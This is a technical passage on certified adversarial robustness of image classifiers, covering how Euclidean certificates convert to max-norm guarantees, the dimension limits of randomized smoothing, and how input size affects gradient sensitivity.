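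The next table converts LipNeXt's results to the max norm. The CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters and used additional generated images in training. The ImageNet networks have 2 billion parameters each, and Hu and colleagues trained a separate one for each radius. They don't give LipNeXt's ImageNet resolution, so the conversions assume 224 by 224 pixels, the resolution LiResNet used.

| Dataset | Accuracy without changes | Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy | Equivalent max-norm radius |
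|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 36/255 | 81.7% | 0.65/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 72/255 | 68.6% | 1.30/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 108/255 | 55.8% | 1.95/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 45.5% | 36/255 | 35.0% | 0.32/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 45.5% | 108/255 | 18.0% | 0.97/255 |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 36/255 | 41.2% | 0.09/255 |
| ImageNet | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% | 0.66/255 |

On ImageNet, neither converted radius reaches a single step of 1/255. The Euclidean radius of 1 covers a one-step change to any 65,025 of the 150,528 values, but not to all of them. Better networks have raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from LiResNet's 35.0% to 41.2%, but they have not changed the conversion factor, so the equivalent max-norm radius is still 0.09/255.

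The CIFAR-10 results lose less in the conversion than the factor of 55 might suggest. A Euclidean radius of 108/255 almost covers the usual max-norm budget of 2/255, which requires a radius of about 111/255. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8% at the Euclidean radius of 108/255, so it must be slightly lower at the max-norm budget of 2/255, even though its training did not involve the max norm.

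On CIFAR-10, a max-norm guarantee at 8/255 requires a certified Euclidean radius of 1.74. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reports certified accuracies of 52.2% at a radius of 0.5 and 35.1% at a radius of 1 for an extended LiResNet with extra orthogonal layers near its output. These radii convert to max-norm budgets of 2.3/255 and 4.6/255, well short of 8/255. By comparison, *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports a certified accuracy of 40.06% at 8/255 for a network designed for the max norm.

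Attacks help show how much of this shortfall is real. BRONet, the Euclidean network with block reflector layers, kept 68.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under max-norm attacks of 2/255. Hu and colleagues report that its certified accuracy is 42.5% at a Euclidean radius of 108/255, which converts to a max-norm radius of 1.95/255. So near 2/255, its accuracy under attack is about 26 points higher than the certified accuracy from the conversion.

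Changing the norm explains only part of that gap. Before any conversion, the extended LiResNet already has a 16-point gap at the same Euclidean radius, with 53.5% of the images certified and 69.6% surviving attack. The attacks may also have missed some adversarial examples. A better max-norm proof might recover part of the remaining gap.

At 8/255, most of BRONet's shortfall comes from the network itself, so a better proof would not help much. No valid method could certify more than 21.0% of the images, about half of what the max-norm network achieved, because on all the others BRONet was already wrong or an attack of that size changed its answer.

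### One conversion or a bound for every layer

Instead of converting at the end, one can bound each layer's gain in the max norm and multiply the bounds. For length-preserving networks, this usually gives a much looser bound, as Hadamard matrices show. A Hadamard matrix has entries of 1 and −1 and perpendicular rows. Dividing an n by n Hadamard matrix by √n makes it orthogonal, so its Euclidean gain is 1. Each row then has n entries of size 1/√n, so the max-norm gain, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, is √n.

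For n = 4, one such matrix is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1\\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1\\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer maps (1, 1, 1, 1) to (2, 0, 0, 0), which doubles the max norm, and applying it again returns (1, 1, 1, 1). Composing two such layers gives a map whose true max-norm Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of the layers' individual constants is 4.

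The eight-layer example with weights of 1/8 and −1/8 used normalized Hadamard matrices with n = 64. If the matrix is symmetric and there are no activations, every second layer undoes the one before it, and the true constant is easy to find.

| Number of layers | True max-norm constant | Bound from one conversion | Product of the layers' max-norm gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 64 |
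| 3 | 8 | 8 | 512 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 16.8 million |

The single conversion overestimates the constant when the number of layers is even, by a factor of at most √n. The conversion factor depends only on the number of inputs to the network. For CIFAR-10 images, it is 55.4 regardless of how many hidden layers the network has or how wide they are.

The same calculation for LipNeXt gives an absurdly large number. Its 512-million-parameter version has 32 blocks, each applying two orthogonal matrices with 2,896 rows. In a random orthogonal matrix of that size, the absolute values in a row sum to about 0.8 × √2,896, or 43. If the trained matrices are similar, their 64 max-norm gains multiply to more than 10¹⁰⁰, whereas converting the finished Euclidean certificate loses a factor of only 55.4.

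But bounding each layer in the max norm can also give the smaller bound. If every layer only reorders its inputs, each max-norm gain is 1 and so is their product, while the conversion still adds a factor of √d. Both methods give valid upper bounds, so one can compute both and keep the smaller.

The product isn't always loose when it is large, either. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues give an example from the training of their max-norm network, whose units compute the distance from their input to a stored vector. Max-norm distances are hard to train with, so they begin with ℓp distances for p = 8 and raise p gradually. A layer of such units with n inputs has a max-norm gain of at most n^(1/p). The network has 3,072 inputs and six layers, and the last five layers each receive 5,120 values. The product is

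$$3072^{1/8} \times 5120^{5/8} \approx 568 .$$

In their experiments this bound was fairly tight, so the growth here was mostly real. The growth shrinks as p rises, and by p = 1,000, where training ends, the product is only about 1.05.

### From the max norm back to the Euclidean norm

The reverse conversion, from max-norm to Euclidean, doesn't reduce the certified radius. A Euclidean ball of radius r fits inside the cube that allows every coordinate to change by up to r, so a max-norm certificate of 8/255 is also a Euclidean certificate of 8/255. In terms of gradients, ‖g‖₂ is never larger than ‖g‖₁.

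Converting a max-norm guarantee into a Euclidean one leaves the radius unchanged, which can understate the true Euclidean radius by a factor of √d. For example, a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images with equal weights and a max-norm radius of 8/255 has a true Euclidean radius of 443/255, or 1.74, but the conversion guarantees only 8/255. The conversion is exact only when the gradient has a single nonzero entry, which is the case where converting from Euclidean to max norm loses the most. A Euclidean certificate of 36/255 becomes 0.65/255 in the max norm and remains 0.65/255 when converted back.

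Certificates in two norms can do better together than either one alone. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, start from an image with an ℓ1 certificate of radius ε₁ and a max-norm certificate of radius ε∞. They assume that neither ball contains the other, which means that ε₁ is between ε∞ and d · ε∞. Simple inclusion gives a Euclidean radius equal to the larger of ε∞ and ε₁/√d. Using the union of the two balls exactly gives

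$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}},$$

which is barely an improvement when d is large.

The larger gain comes from the convex hull of the two balls, which consists of both balls and every point on a straight line between any two of their points. If the scores are linear in the input, apart from constants, then each rival class wins on one side of a flat boundary. When both balls lie on the safe side, so does every point between them. The Euclidean certificate can therefore extend to the largest ball inside the hull. Its radius is

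$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^2}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty},$$

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. If that ratio is a whole number, the two sides are equal.

Dual norms give a quick proof of the simpler bound. Let m be the score gap and g its gradient. The ℓ1 certificate requires that no single slope exceed m/ε₁, and the max-norm certificate requires that the absolute slopes sum to at most m/ε∞. Since

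$$\|g\|_2^2 = \sum_i |g_i|\,|g_i| \;\le\; \|g\|_\infty \|g\|_1 \;\le\; \frac{m^2}{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty},$$

the Euclidean distance m/‖g‖₂ is at least √(ε₁ε∞). The ℓ1 certificate limits how steep any one coordinate can be, and the max-norm certificate limits how many coordinates can be that steep. The input dimension has dropped out altogether.

With the radii that Croce and Hein use in their experiments, the three methods give these Euclidean radii:

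| Dataset | ε₁ | ε∞ | Simple inclusion | Exact union | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 2/255 | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.125 |

The advantage over the union is greatest, at about d^(1/4)/√2, when ε₁/ε∞ equals √d. Croce and Hein calculate this maximum as 3.8 for MNIST and 5.3 for CIFAR-10.

This method finds certificates for norms between ℓ1 and the max norm, but it can't remove the loss in converting a Euclidean certificate to a max-norm one. Adding an ℓ1 certificate would rule out gradients with one very steep coordinate, but the worst gradients for this conversion have many small slopes of equal size. If the ℓ1 radius ε₁ is at most √d times the Euclidean radius, a gradient with slopes of equal size in every coordinate can satisfy both certificates, and the max-norm radius can still be √d times smaller than the Euclidean radius.

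The convex hull argument also needs a flat boundary. A network's boundary can bend inwards and cut into the hull without touching either ball. Croce and Hein avoid this problem by working inside the region around an image where a ReLU network is linear. They use the dual-norm formula to compute the ℓ1 and max-norm distances to the edges of that region and to the class boundaries within it. The smallest distance in each norm replaces the corresponding ε₁ or ε∞.

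In ordinary networks the edges are usually too close for this to prove much, so Croce and Hein add a training penalty, MMR-Universal, that pushes the edges and the class boundaries away from the training images in the two norms. They then checked the networks with separate verification methods, counting an image as certified only if it was safe in all three of the ℓ1, Euclidean and max-norm balls. The Euclidean radii were 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. On the first 1,000 test images, certified accuracy was 79.2% for MNIST and 35.4% for CIFAR-10. No other training method they tried exceeded 0.1% on MNIST or 2.0% on CIFAR-10. The penalty reduced ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 53.0%, compared with 76.7% for standard training.

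A certificate in one norm may prove little in another. One of the competing MNIST networks, trained for max-norm robustness, had a certified accuracy of 95.6% at a max-norm radius of 0.1. At a Euclidean radius of 0.3, the verifier could not certify a single image, although the network's error under Euclidean attacks was only 2.8%. A later paper, *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), uses the convex hull result to justify training against ℓ1 and max-norm attacks alone, on the grounds that this should also give some robustness in the norms between them. For networks with curved boundaries, this reasoning is a heuristic and does not provide a certificate.

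## Randomized smoothing and its limit in high dimensions

Randomized smoothing gives any classifier a Euclidean certificate by taking a majority vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the input. Converting that certificate to the max norm shrinks its radius by the usual factor of √d, but smoothing can use different types of noise. When Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how well Gaussian noise works for the Euclidean norm, they suspected that other noise would work similarly well for other norms. In 2020, three groups proved that no choice of noise avoids the factor of √d in the max norm if the certificate uses only the results of the vote.

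### From a vote to a Lipschitz constant

Smoothing starts from an ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier. To classify an image x, one makes many copies of it, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the top answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The certified Euclidean radius is

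$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

Cohen and colleagues proved this formula with a lemma from hypothesis testing. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derived it again as a Lipschitz bound. The argument limits how fast the probability of any one class can change. Let F be 1 where f gives that class and 0 elsewhere, and let z be standard normal noise, so that p(x) is the average of F(x + σz). The base classifier can jump from one answer to another, but this average is smooth. By a result called Stein's lemma, its slope in a direction u of length 1 is

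$$u\cdot\nabla p(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot z)\,F(x+\sigma z)\big].$$

Here u · z is itself a standard normal variable. Since F is always 0 or 1 and averages to p, the right-hand side is largest when F equals 1 exactly where u · z is largest. Its value is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the two densities cancel in the chain rule:

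$$\big\|\nabla\,\Phi^{-1}(p(x))\big\|_2 \le \frac{1}{\sigma}.$$

After the transform Φ⁻¹, each class score has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep the base classifier is. This bound applies to each score separately, so the radius is half the margin divided by 1/σ, as in the formula above.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the usual procedure classifies 100,000 noisy copies of the image and finds a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. It uses this bound as p_A and sets p_B to 1 − p_A. The radius is then σΦ⁻¹(p_A), or 0.58 if σ = 0.25 and the lower bound is 0.99. Even if every copy gets the same label, the lower bound is only 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the image harder to recognise.

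### Why other noise does not help

For certifying robustness in the max norm, noise spread evenly over a cube is much worse than Gaussian noise, even though a cube has the shape of a max-norm ball and Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, like a Euclidean ball. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that if the noise in each of d coordinates is uniform between −b and b, the certified max-norm radius is below 2b/d. To certify a CIFAR-10 image at a radius of 2/255, b would have to be more than 12, while colour values run only from 0 to 1.

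Their main theorem covers certificates that use only p_A and p_B, with noise drawn independently for each coordinate from the same continuous, symmetric distribution. The proof constructs a base classifier for which any such certificate must hold. This classifier sums the coordinates of its input and returns "one" if the sum is at most a threshold s₁ and "two" if it is at least s₂. The proof places x at the origin and chooses the thresholds so that the two outputs have probabilities p_A and p_B, with p_A at least 1/2.

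Now shift every coordinate by ε. The sum moves by dε, and by symmetry the two answers tie when it has moved by (s₁ + s₂)/2. A valid certificate therefore can't exceed ε = (s₁ + s₂)/(2d). But the thresholds can't be very large, because the sum of d independent noise values has a standard deviation of only √d · σ. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable strays far from its mean, gives

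$$s_1 \le \frac{\sqrt{d}\,\sigma}{\sqrt{2(1-p_A)}}, \qquad s_2 \le \frac{\sqrt{d}\,\sigma}{\sqrt{2p_B}}, \qquad \varepsilon \le \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right).$$

The d shifts of ε have the same sign, so they add up to dε, while the noise partly cancels and its sum grows only like √d. For an ℓp norm with p above 2, the same argument gives a radius that shrinks like d^(1/p − 1/2), which becomes 1/√d in the max norm.

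With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the limit is about 7.1σ/√d, and the converted Gaussian certificate is 2.3σ/√d. So for the same σ, p_A and p_B, other noise of this kind could improve the radius by a factor of about three at most. It might still help if the base classifier were more accurate under it, but Kumar and colleagues found no sign of this on CIFAR-10. They retrained a network for each shape of noise, and p_A depended on σ but hardly on the shape.

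*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) covers any fixed noise distribution, including noise that is correlated between pixels. It considers certificates that depend on the gap between the top two vote shares and hold for every base classifier. Such a certificate requires noise whose distribution barely changes under any allowed shift, since otherwise some base classifier could distinguish the shifted noise from the original. In the max norm, the allowed shifts include at least d/2 perpendicular ones, built like the rows of a Hadamard matrix, each with a Euclidean length of at least ε√(d/2). The noise must be wide in all these directions at once, so for at least 99% of the coordinates, its variance must grow in proportion to dε², or d^(1−2/p)ε² for an $\ell_p$ norm with p above 2.

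This is a limit on the noise, and a good enough base classifier might in principle tolerate a lot of it. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) limits the radius itself. Its theorem covers every smoothing scheme, even one that changes the noise from one input to the next, if the certificate uses only the probability of the correct label. The theorem also assumes that some base classifier can still distinguish any two inputs at least 1 apart after the noise is added. Without a condition like this, enormous noise would give a perfectly robust classifier that always returns the same answer. Under these conditions, the certified ℓp radius is at most a constant times d^(1/p − 1/2) for p above 2, and Gaussian noise reaches that rate.

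Wu and colleagues (2021) proved a related bound for the Euclidean norm, which Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) restate in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*. It applies to certificates based on the top vote share, p_A, for any continuous noise distribution symmetric about the origin. The certified radius is less than 5/√d times the length that the noise stays below with probability about p_A. This bound shrinks like 1/√d, as Xia and colleagues describe, only if the total length of the noise stays fixed. The length of Gaussian noise is about σ√d, so for a fixed σ the bound stays near 5σ in every dimension, and the Euclidean certificate does not have the max-norm certificate's dimension problem.

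All these theorems limit how much robustness can be proved from the vote alone, and a particular smoothed network may be more robust than its certificate. Kumar and colleagues' proof uses the linear classifier with equal weights, for which the √d loss actually occurs. A trained network may be very different but can produce the same vote, so a certificate based only on that vote must hold for both.

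### Converted certificates in practice

Despite the √d loss, smoothing was the best available method for small max-norm budgets in 2020. Salman and colleagues had improved its Euclidean certificates by training the base classifier adversarially. For each training image, they searched for a small change that lowered the correct class's score averaged over a few noisy copies, then trained the network on noisy versions of the changed image. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 1 from 22% to 38%. Blum and colleagues replaced the adversarial part of the training with TRADES, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on the original and the changed image.

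The table shows the accuracies that these Euclidean certificates give in the max norm. The third column lists the least noise that can reach the required radius with 100,000 copies.

| Max-norm budget on CIFAR-10 | Euclidean radius needed | Smallest usable σ | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.435 | 0.11 | 62.6% (Blum and colleagues) |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.46 | 24–25% (Salman and colleagues) |
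| 16/255 | 3.48 | 0.91 | at most 17% (Salman and colleagues) |

At 2/255, Blum and colleagues list five methods that certify the max norm directly, with certified accuracies of 45.9% to 54.0%. Two smoothed networks did better, one reaching 62.6% and the other, by Salman and colleagues, 60.8%. They were also more accurate on unchanged images, at 78.8% and 82.1%, compared with at most 72.0% for the direct methods. The 62.6% is also higher than the just under 55.8% that follows from LipNeXt's much newer Euclidean certificate, although LipNeXt's guarantee is deterministic.

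The advantage disappears at larger budgets. The result at 8/255 comes from a Euclidean radius of 1.75, where Salman and colleagues certified 24% of the images, or 25% with extra training data, both well below the 40.06% of the max-norm network by Zhang and colleagues. Salman and colleagues report no accuracy at the radius needed for 16/255, but at 2.25, the largest radius they list for CIFAR-10, their best network certified only 17%. Always answering with the same class would certify 10% at any radius. The amount of noise explains much of the decline. When Kumar and colleagues trained with σ = 1, the network could not certify the median CIFAR-10 image at any radius.

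The conversion shrinks the radius more on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues certified 56% of its images at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 and 17% at 3.5. These radii convert to 0.33/255 and 2.3/255 in the max norm. Certifying a max-norm radius of 8/255 would require σ to be at least 3.2, several times the full range of a colour value.

Cohen and colleagues argued that higher resolution should make up for the larger dimension. If an image's side length doubles, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ can double without making the image harder to classify. The Euclidean radius then doubles, which cancels the doubling of √d. This argument works for images that differ only in scale. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels, raised σ in proportion, and found similar max-norm certified accuracies at all three sizes.

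But people usually use larger images because the task needs the extra detail. Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and found that the Euclidean radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet. The max-norm radius therefore fell by a factor of nearly 7, the ratio of the two values of √d.

### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

Images occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses this by projecting each image onto a lower-dimensional subspace before classifying it. For each colour channel in CIFAR-10, it keeps the 200 directions, out of 1,024, along which the images vary most. The projection removes most of the noise, so σ can be up to √(1,024/200) ≈ 2.3 times larger without increasing the total noise that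 reaches the classifier.

The projection improves the trade-off between accuracy on unchanged images and certified Euclidean robustness at larger radii. Among networks that certify at least 35% of CIFAR-10 images at a Euclidean radius of 1, the projection method classifies about 65% of unchanged images correctly, compared with about 50% for Salman and colleagues' method. At very small radii the older method is better, because the projection discards some useful detail.

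For the max norm, what matters is how long a change can be after the projection Π. If no coordinate changes by more than ε, the projected change has a Euclidean length of at most ‖Π‖∞→₂ · ε, where ‖Π‖∞→₂ is the gain of Π from the max norm to the Euclidean norm. A Euclidean radius R therefore converts to

$$\varepsilon = \frac{R}{\|\Pi\|_{\infty\to 2}}, \qquad \sqrt{r} \le \|\Pi\|_{\infty\to 2} \le \sqrt{d}.$$

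Since this gain is hard to compute exactly, Awasthi and colleagues give a fast algorithm that always returns an upper bound.

A small r does not guarantee a small gain. The gain equals the largest ℓ1 norm of any vector of Euclidean length 1 in the subspace, so a single dense direction is enough to make it large. For example, if the subspace contains the direction that brightens every pixel equally, the projection leaves uniform brightening unchanged, and the conversion factor is still √d. A projection that preserves an image's overall brightness, as most useful ones would, therefore does not improve the conversion factor for changes to pixel values.

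Awasthi and colleagues instead measure changes using the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Their max-norm certificate limits the largest change to any pattern's coefficient. Uniform brightness is then a single coordinate, and they find subspaces that have a small gain and still capture most of the image. But the certificate does not guarantee robustness to pixel changes of the same size. Brightening one 32 by 32 channel by 2/255 changes a single coefficient by 64/255, so a certificate for coefficient changes of 2/255 does not cover it.

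*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also smooths in a low-dimensional space, and aims for a larger certified region. A projected classifier ignores any change perpendicular to its subspace, so the certified region can extend very far in those directions. The largest cube that fits inside the region may still be small, because the region is limited in directions within the subspace.

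The dual smoothing method of Xia and colleagues splits the image instead. Two fixed pixel patterns divide it into two half-size images, a separate classifier votes on noisy copies of each, and the method adds up the vote shares. If the classifiers give the correct class probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the runner-up gets all the rest, the Euclidean radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)+\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big).$$

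The answer can change only if the lengths of the changes to the two halves add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The smallest combined Euclidean length that meets this condition is this bound divided by √2, which occurs when the two changes are equally long.

If each half-image classifier is as confident as a classifier of the whole image, the radius is √2 times larger than with ordinary smoothing. This requires each half to contain nearly all the information needed to classify the image, which is plausible for photographs because neighbouring pixels are similar. The certificate is Euclidean, and converting it to the max norm still divides the radius by √d. On CIFAR-10, the gain is equivalent to reducing the conversion factor from 55 to 39, and it does not grow with resolution.

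### Using more than the vote

The impossibility results also do not rule out certificates that use more information about the smoothed classifier. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, estimate the gradient of the smoothed score as well as its value. The gradient helps exclude more vulnerable base classifiers that would produce the same vote. With Gaussian noise, the value and all the derivatives at a single point determine the smoothed score everywhere. Knowing them all would therefore give the exact region where the top class keeps a majority, and the 1/√d limit would not apply. Using only the value and the gradient, Mohapatra and colleagues obtained large gains in the ℓ1 norm and some improvement in the max norm on CIFAR-10.

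Another method, double sampling, takes a second vote with a different noise distribution. The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* by Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023) reports that the method's inventors proved it can certify Euclidean radii that grow like √d, which would cancel the loss in the conversion. However, the method adds computation to a vote that already needs about 100,000 runs of the network. Yang and colleagues note that one earlier method, which computes many statistics of the base classifier, is 100 times slower than using the vote alone.

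## Whether larger inputs make networks more sensitive

So far, the factor of √d has limited what one can prove about a network whose input size is fixed. Many researchers have also suspected that networks with more inputs really are easier to fool. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an influential argument for this, which needs only a linear score w · x. With d inputs, an average absolute weight of a and a max-norm budget of ε, the worst change moves the score by

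$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, a\, d .$$

The limit on the change to each input does not depend on d, so in high dimensions many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied such a change to a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at a max-norm budget of 0.25. They attacked deep networks the same way, using the gradient in place of the weights, and concluded that these networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly.

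Going from CIFAR-10 to 224-pixel ImageNet images multiplies d by 49, so the argument implies that the score changes 49 times as much. But it assumes that the average weight a stays fixed, and in practice neurons with more inputs have smaller weights.

### Random weights and the square root of d

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected the argument to account for weights being smaller when there are more inputs. Before training, weights are usually set to random values with a typical size of 1/√d. A sum of d terms with random signs grows like √d, so this choice keeps a neuron's output at about the same size however many inputs it has. An adversarial change of ε per input matches the sign of every weight, so the effects add up to about ε · d · 1/√d = ε√d instead of canceling. The predicted increase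 in sensitivity from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet is therefore a factor of 7 instead of 49.

The gradient of such a neuron has a Euclidean length of about 1 for every d, while its ℓ1 norm, which is the neuron's max-norm Lipschitz constant, grows like √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same for deep ReLU networks, under these assumptions:

- Each ReLU is on half the time, independently of the weights.
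- The neurons form layers, and no path through the network visits a layer twice.
- Each weight has mean zero and a variance of 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to its neuron.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights within a neuron are uncorrelated.
- Every input reaches the output through the same pattern of layer widths. This is exact for fully connected networks and nearly so for convolutional ones, where it fails only at the edges of the image.

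Under these assumptions, each entry of the gradient g of the training loss has a typical size of 1/√d, and so

$$\|g\|_q \propto d^{\,1/q-1/2}.$$

The average squared slope of a logit with respect to one input does not depend on the network's depth or width. The slope is a sum over all the paths between the two on which every ReLU is on, and each path contributes the product of its weights. These products are uncorrelated, so the average squared slope is the sum of their average squares. Each step through a neuron with n inputs multiplies a path's average square by 2/n for the variance of the weight and by 1/2 for the ReLU, or 1/n in total. This is also the probability of that step in a random walk that starts at the logit and moves backwards, choosing uniformly among each neuron's inputs. The walk must end at some input, so the average squared slopes sum to 1 over all d inputs, and by symmetry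 each is 1/d.

The theorem does not cover residual connections, and it concerns gradients, which describe only the effects of very small changes. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that actual adversarial examples exist in random convolutional ReLU networks of any constant depth and any width.

### Comparing budgets across image sizes

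A max-norm budget of 2/255 allows the same change to each pixel at every resolution. A fixed Euclidean budget, if spread over the whole image, allows a fainter change to each pixel as the image grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore scale the budget so that the typical change per pixel stays the same:

$$\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_\infty\, d^{1/p}.$$

This rule also keeps the ratio of the image's Euclidean length to the perturbation's the same. To first order, an attack raises the loss by the budget times the dual norm of the gradient. Since 1/p + 1/q = 1, this product grows like √d in every norm.

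| Norm for the input change | Growth of the gradient's dual norm | Growth of the budget | Growth of the attack's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1/√d | d | √d |
| ℓ2 | none | √d | √d |
| ℓ∞ | √d | none | √d |

In the Euclidean norm, the theorem predicts that a newly initialized network becomes more sensitive as inputs get larger only if the perturbation budget also grows. If the budget is 36/255 for every dataset, as is common for Lipschitz networks, the predicted sensitivity is no higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

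### What training changes

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues varied d without changing the task by copying pixels to enlarge CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size, spreading out the filters to cover similar parts of the picture. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps along the gradient and projects the result back into the allowed ball. The max-norm budget was only 0.08% of the pixel range, or about 0.2/255.

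After ordinary training, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on test images still grew linearly with √d, and the networks became more vulnerable, although their accuracy on unchanged images was the same at all four sizes. Adversarial training with PGD weakened this growth and eventually removed it, at about the training strength where accuracy began to fall. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was then essentially the same at every size, as if the networks had shrunk the images back to 32 pixels.

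Copied pixels add no information, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also took about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256 pixels per side, grouped them into 12 classes and shrank them. Vulnerability again increased with d. But adversarially trained networks had a much better trade-off between accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so the benefit of the extra detail outweighed the harm from the extra dimensions.

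The growth appeared only on test images. On training images, gradient norms fell during training and stopped depending on d, even without adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks return to the gradients they had at initialization away from the training data. Part of the difference may have a simpler cause. The loss gradient weights the differences between the logits' gradients by the probabilities of the wrong classes, which approach zero on images the network has learned. The loss gradient can therefore vanish on those images even if the logits still change steeply with the input.

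Another measurement concerns the ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂. If this ratio is close to √d, the loss of robustness in converting Euclidean radii to max-norm radii is real. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several gradient penalties and forms of adversarial training, at many strengths. When they plotted the average ℓ1 norm of each network's gradient against its average ℓ2 norm, the points lay almost exactly on one straight line. Training that shrinks one norm therefore shrinks the other in proportion, and protection against Euclidean attacks carries over to max-norm attacks. The nearly constant ratio also means that none of these methods made the gradients noticeably sparser.

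If gradient entries behaved like independent random numbers, they would produce such a line, with a slope that scales as √d. The line remained on the enlarged images, but its slope did not simply follow √d, so the trained gradients only partly behave like independent random numbers. The measurements are also averages over test images, whereas a Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest point anywhere.

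### Why the growth is not forced

Take the linear score with weights (3, 4) and copy each input four times, which raises d from 2 to 8. If each weight is divided by 4, every copied input gets the same score as before. In general, with k copies of each input and weights divided by k, the two norms become

$$\sum_i k\,\frac{|w_i|}{k} = \|w\|_1, \qquad \sqrt{\sum_i k\,\Big(\frac{w_i}{k}\Big)^2} = \frac{\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{k}} .$$

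The max-norm constant stays the same. The Euclidean constant falls by a factor of √k, which exactly offsets the growth of the rescaled Euclidean budget. A deep network can get the same result by averaging the copies before its first layer.

But other weights also give the same scores on copied inputs. For example, adding 2 to the weights on two of the four copies and subtracting 2 from the weights on the other two does not change the scores as long as the copies are equal.

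| Weights | Max-norm constant (ℓ1) | Euclidean constant (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 3 and 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Spread evenly: four of 0.75 and four of 1 | 7 | 2.5 |
| The same, with 2 added and subtracted in turn | 16 | 6.2 |

An attacker can make the copies unequal and exploit these extra weights. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) shows that ordinary training does not remove them. Each gradient step on a first-layer weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so if those inputs all lie in a linear subspace, the part of the vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value. Images enlarged from 32 to 256 pixels per side lie in such a subspace, which has 3,072 of the full 196,608 dimensions.

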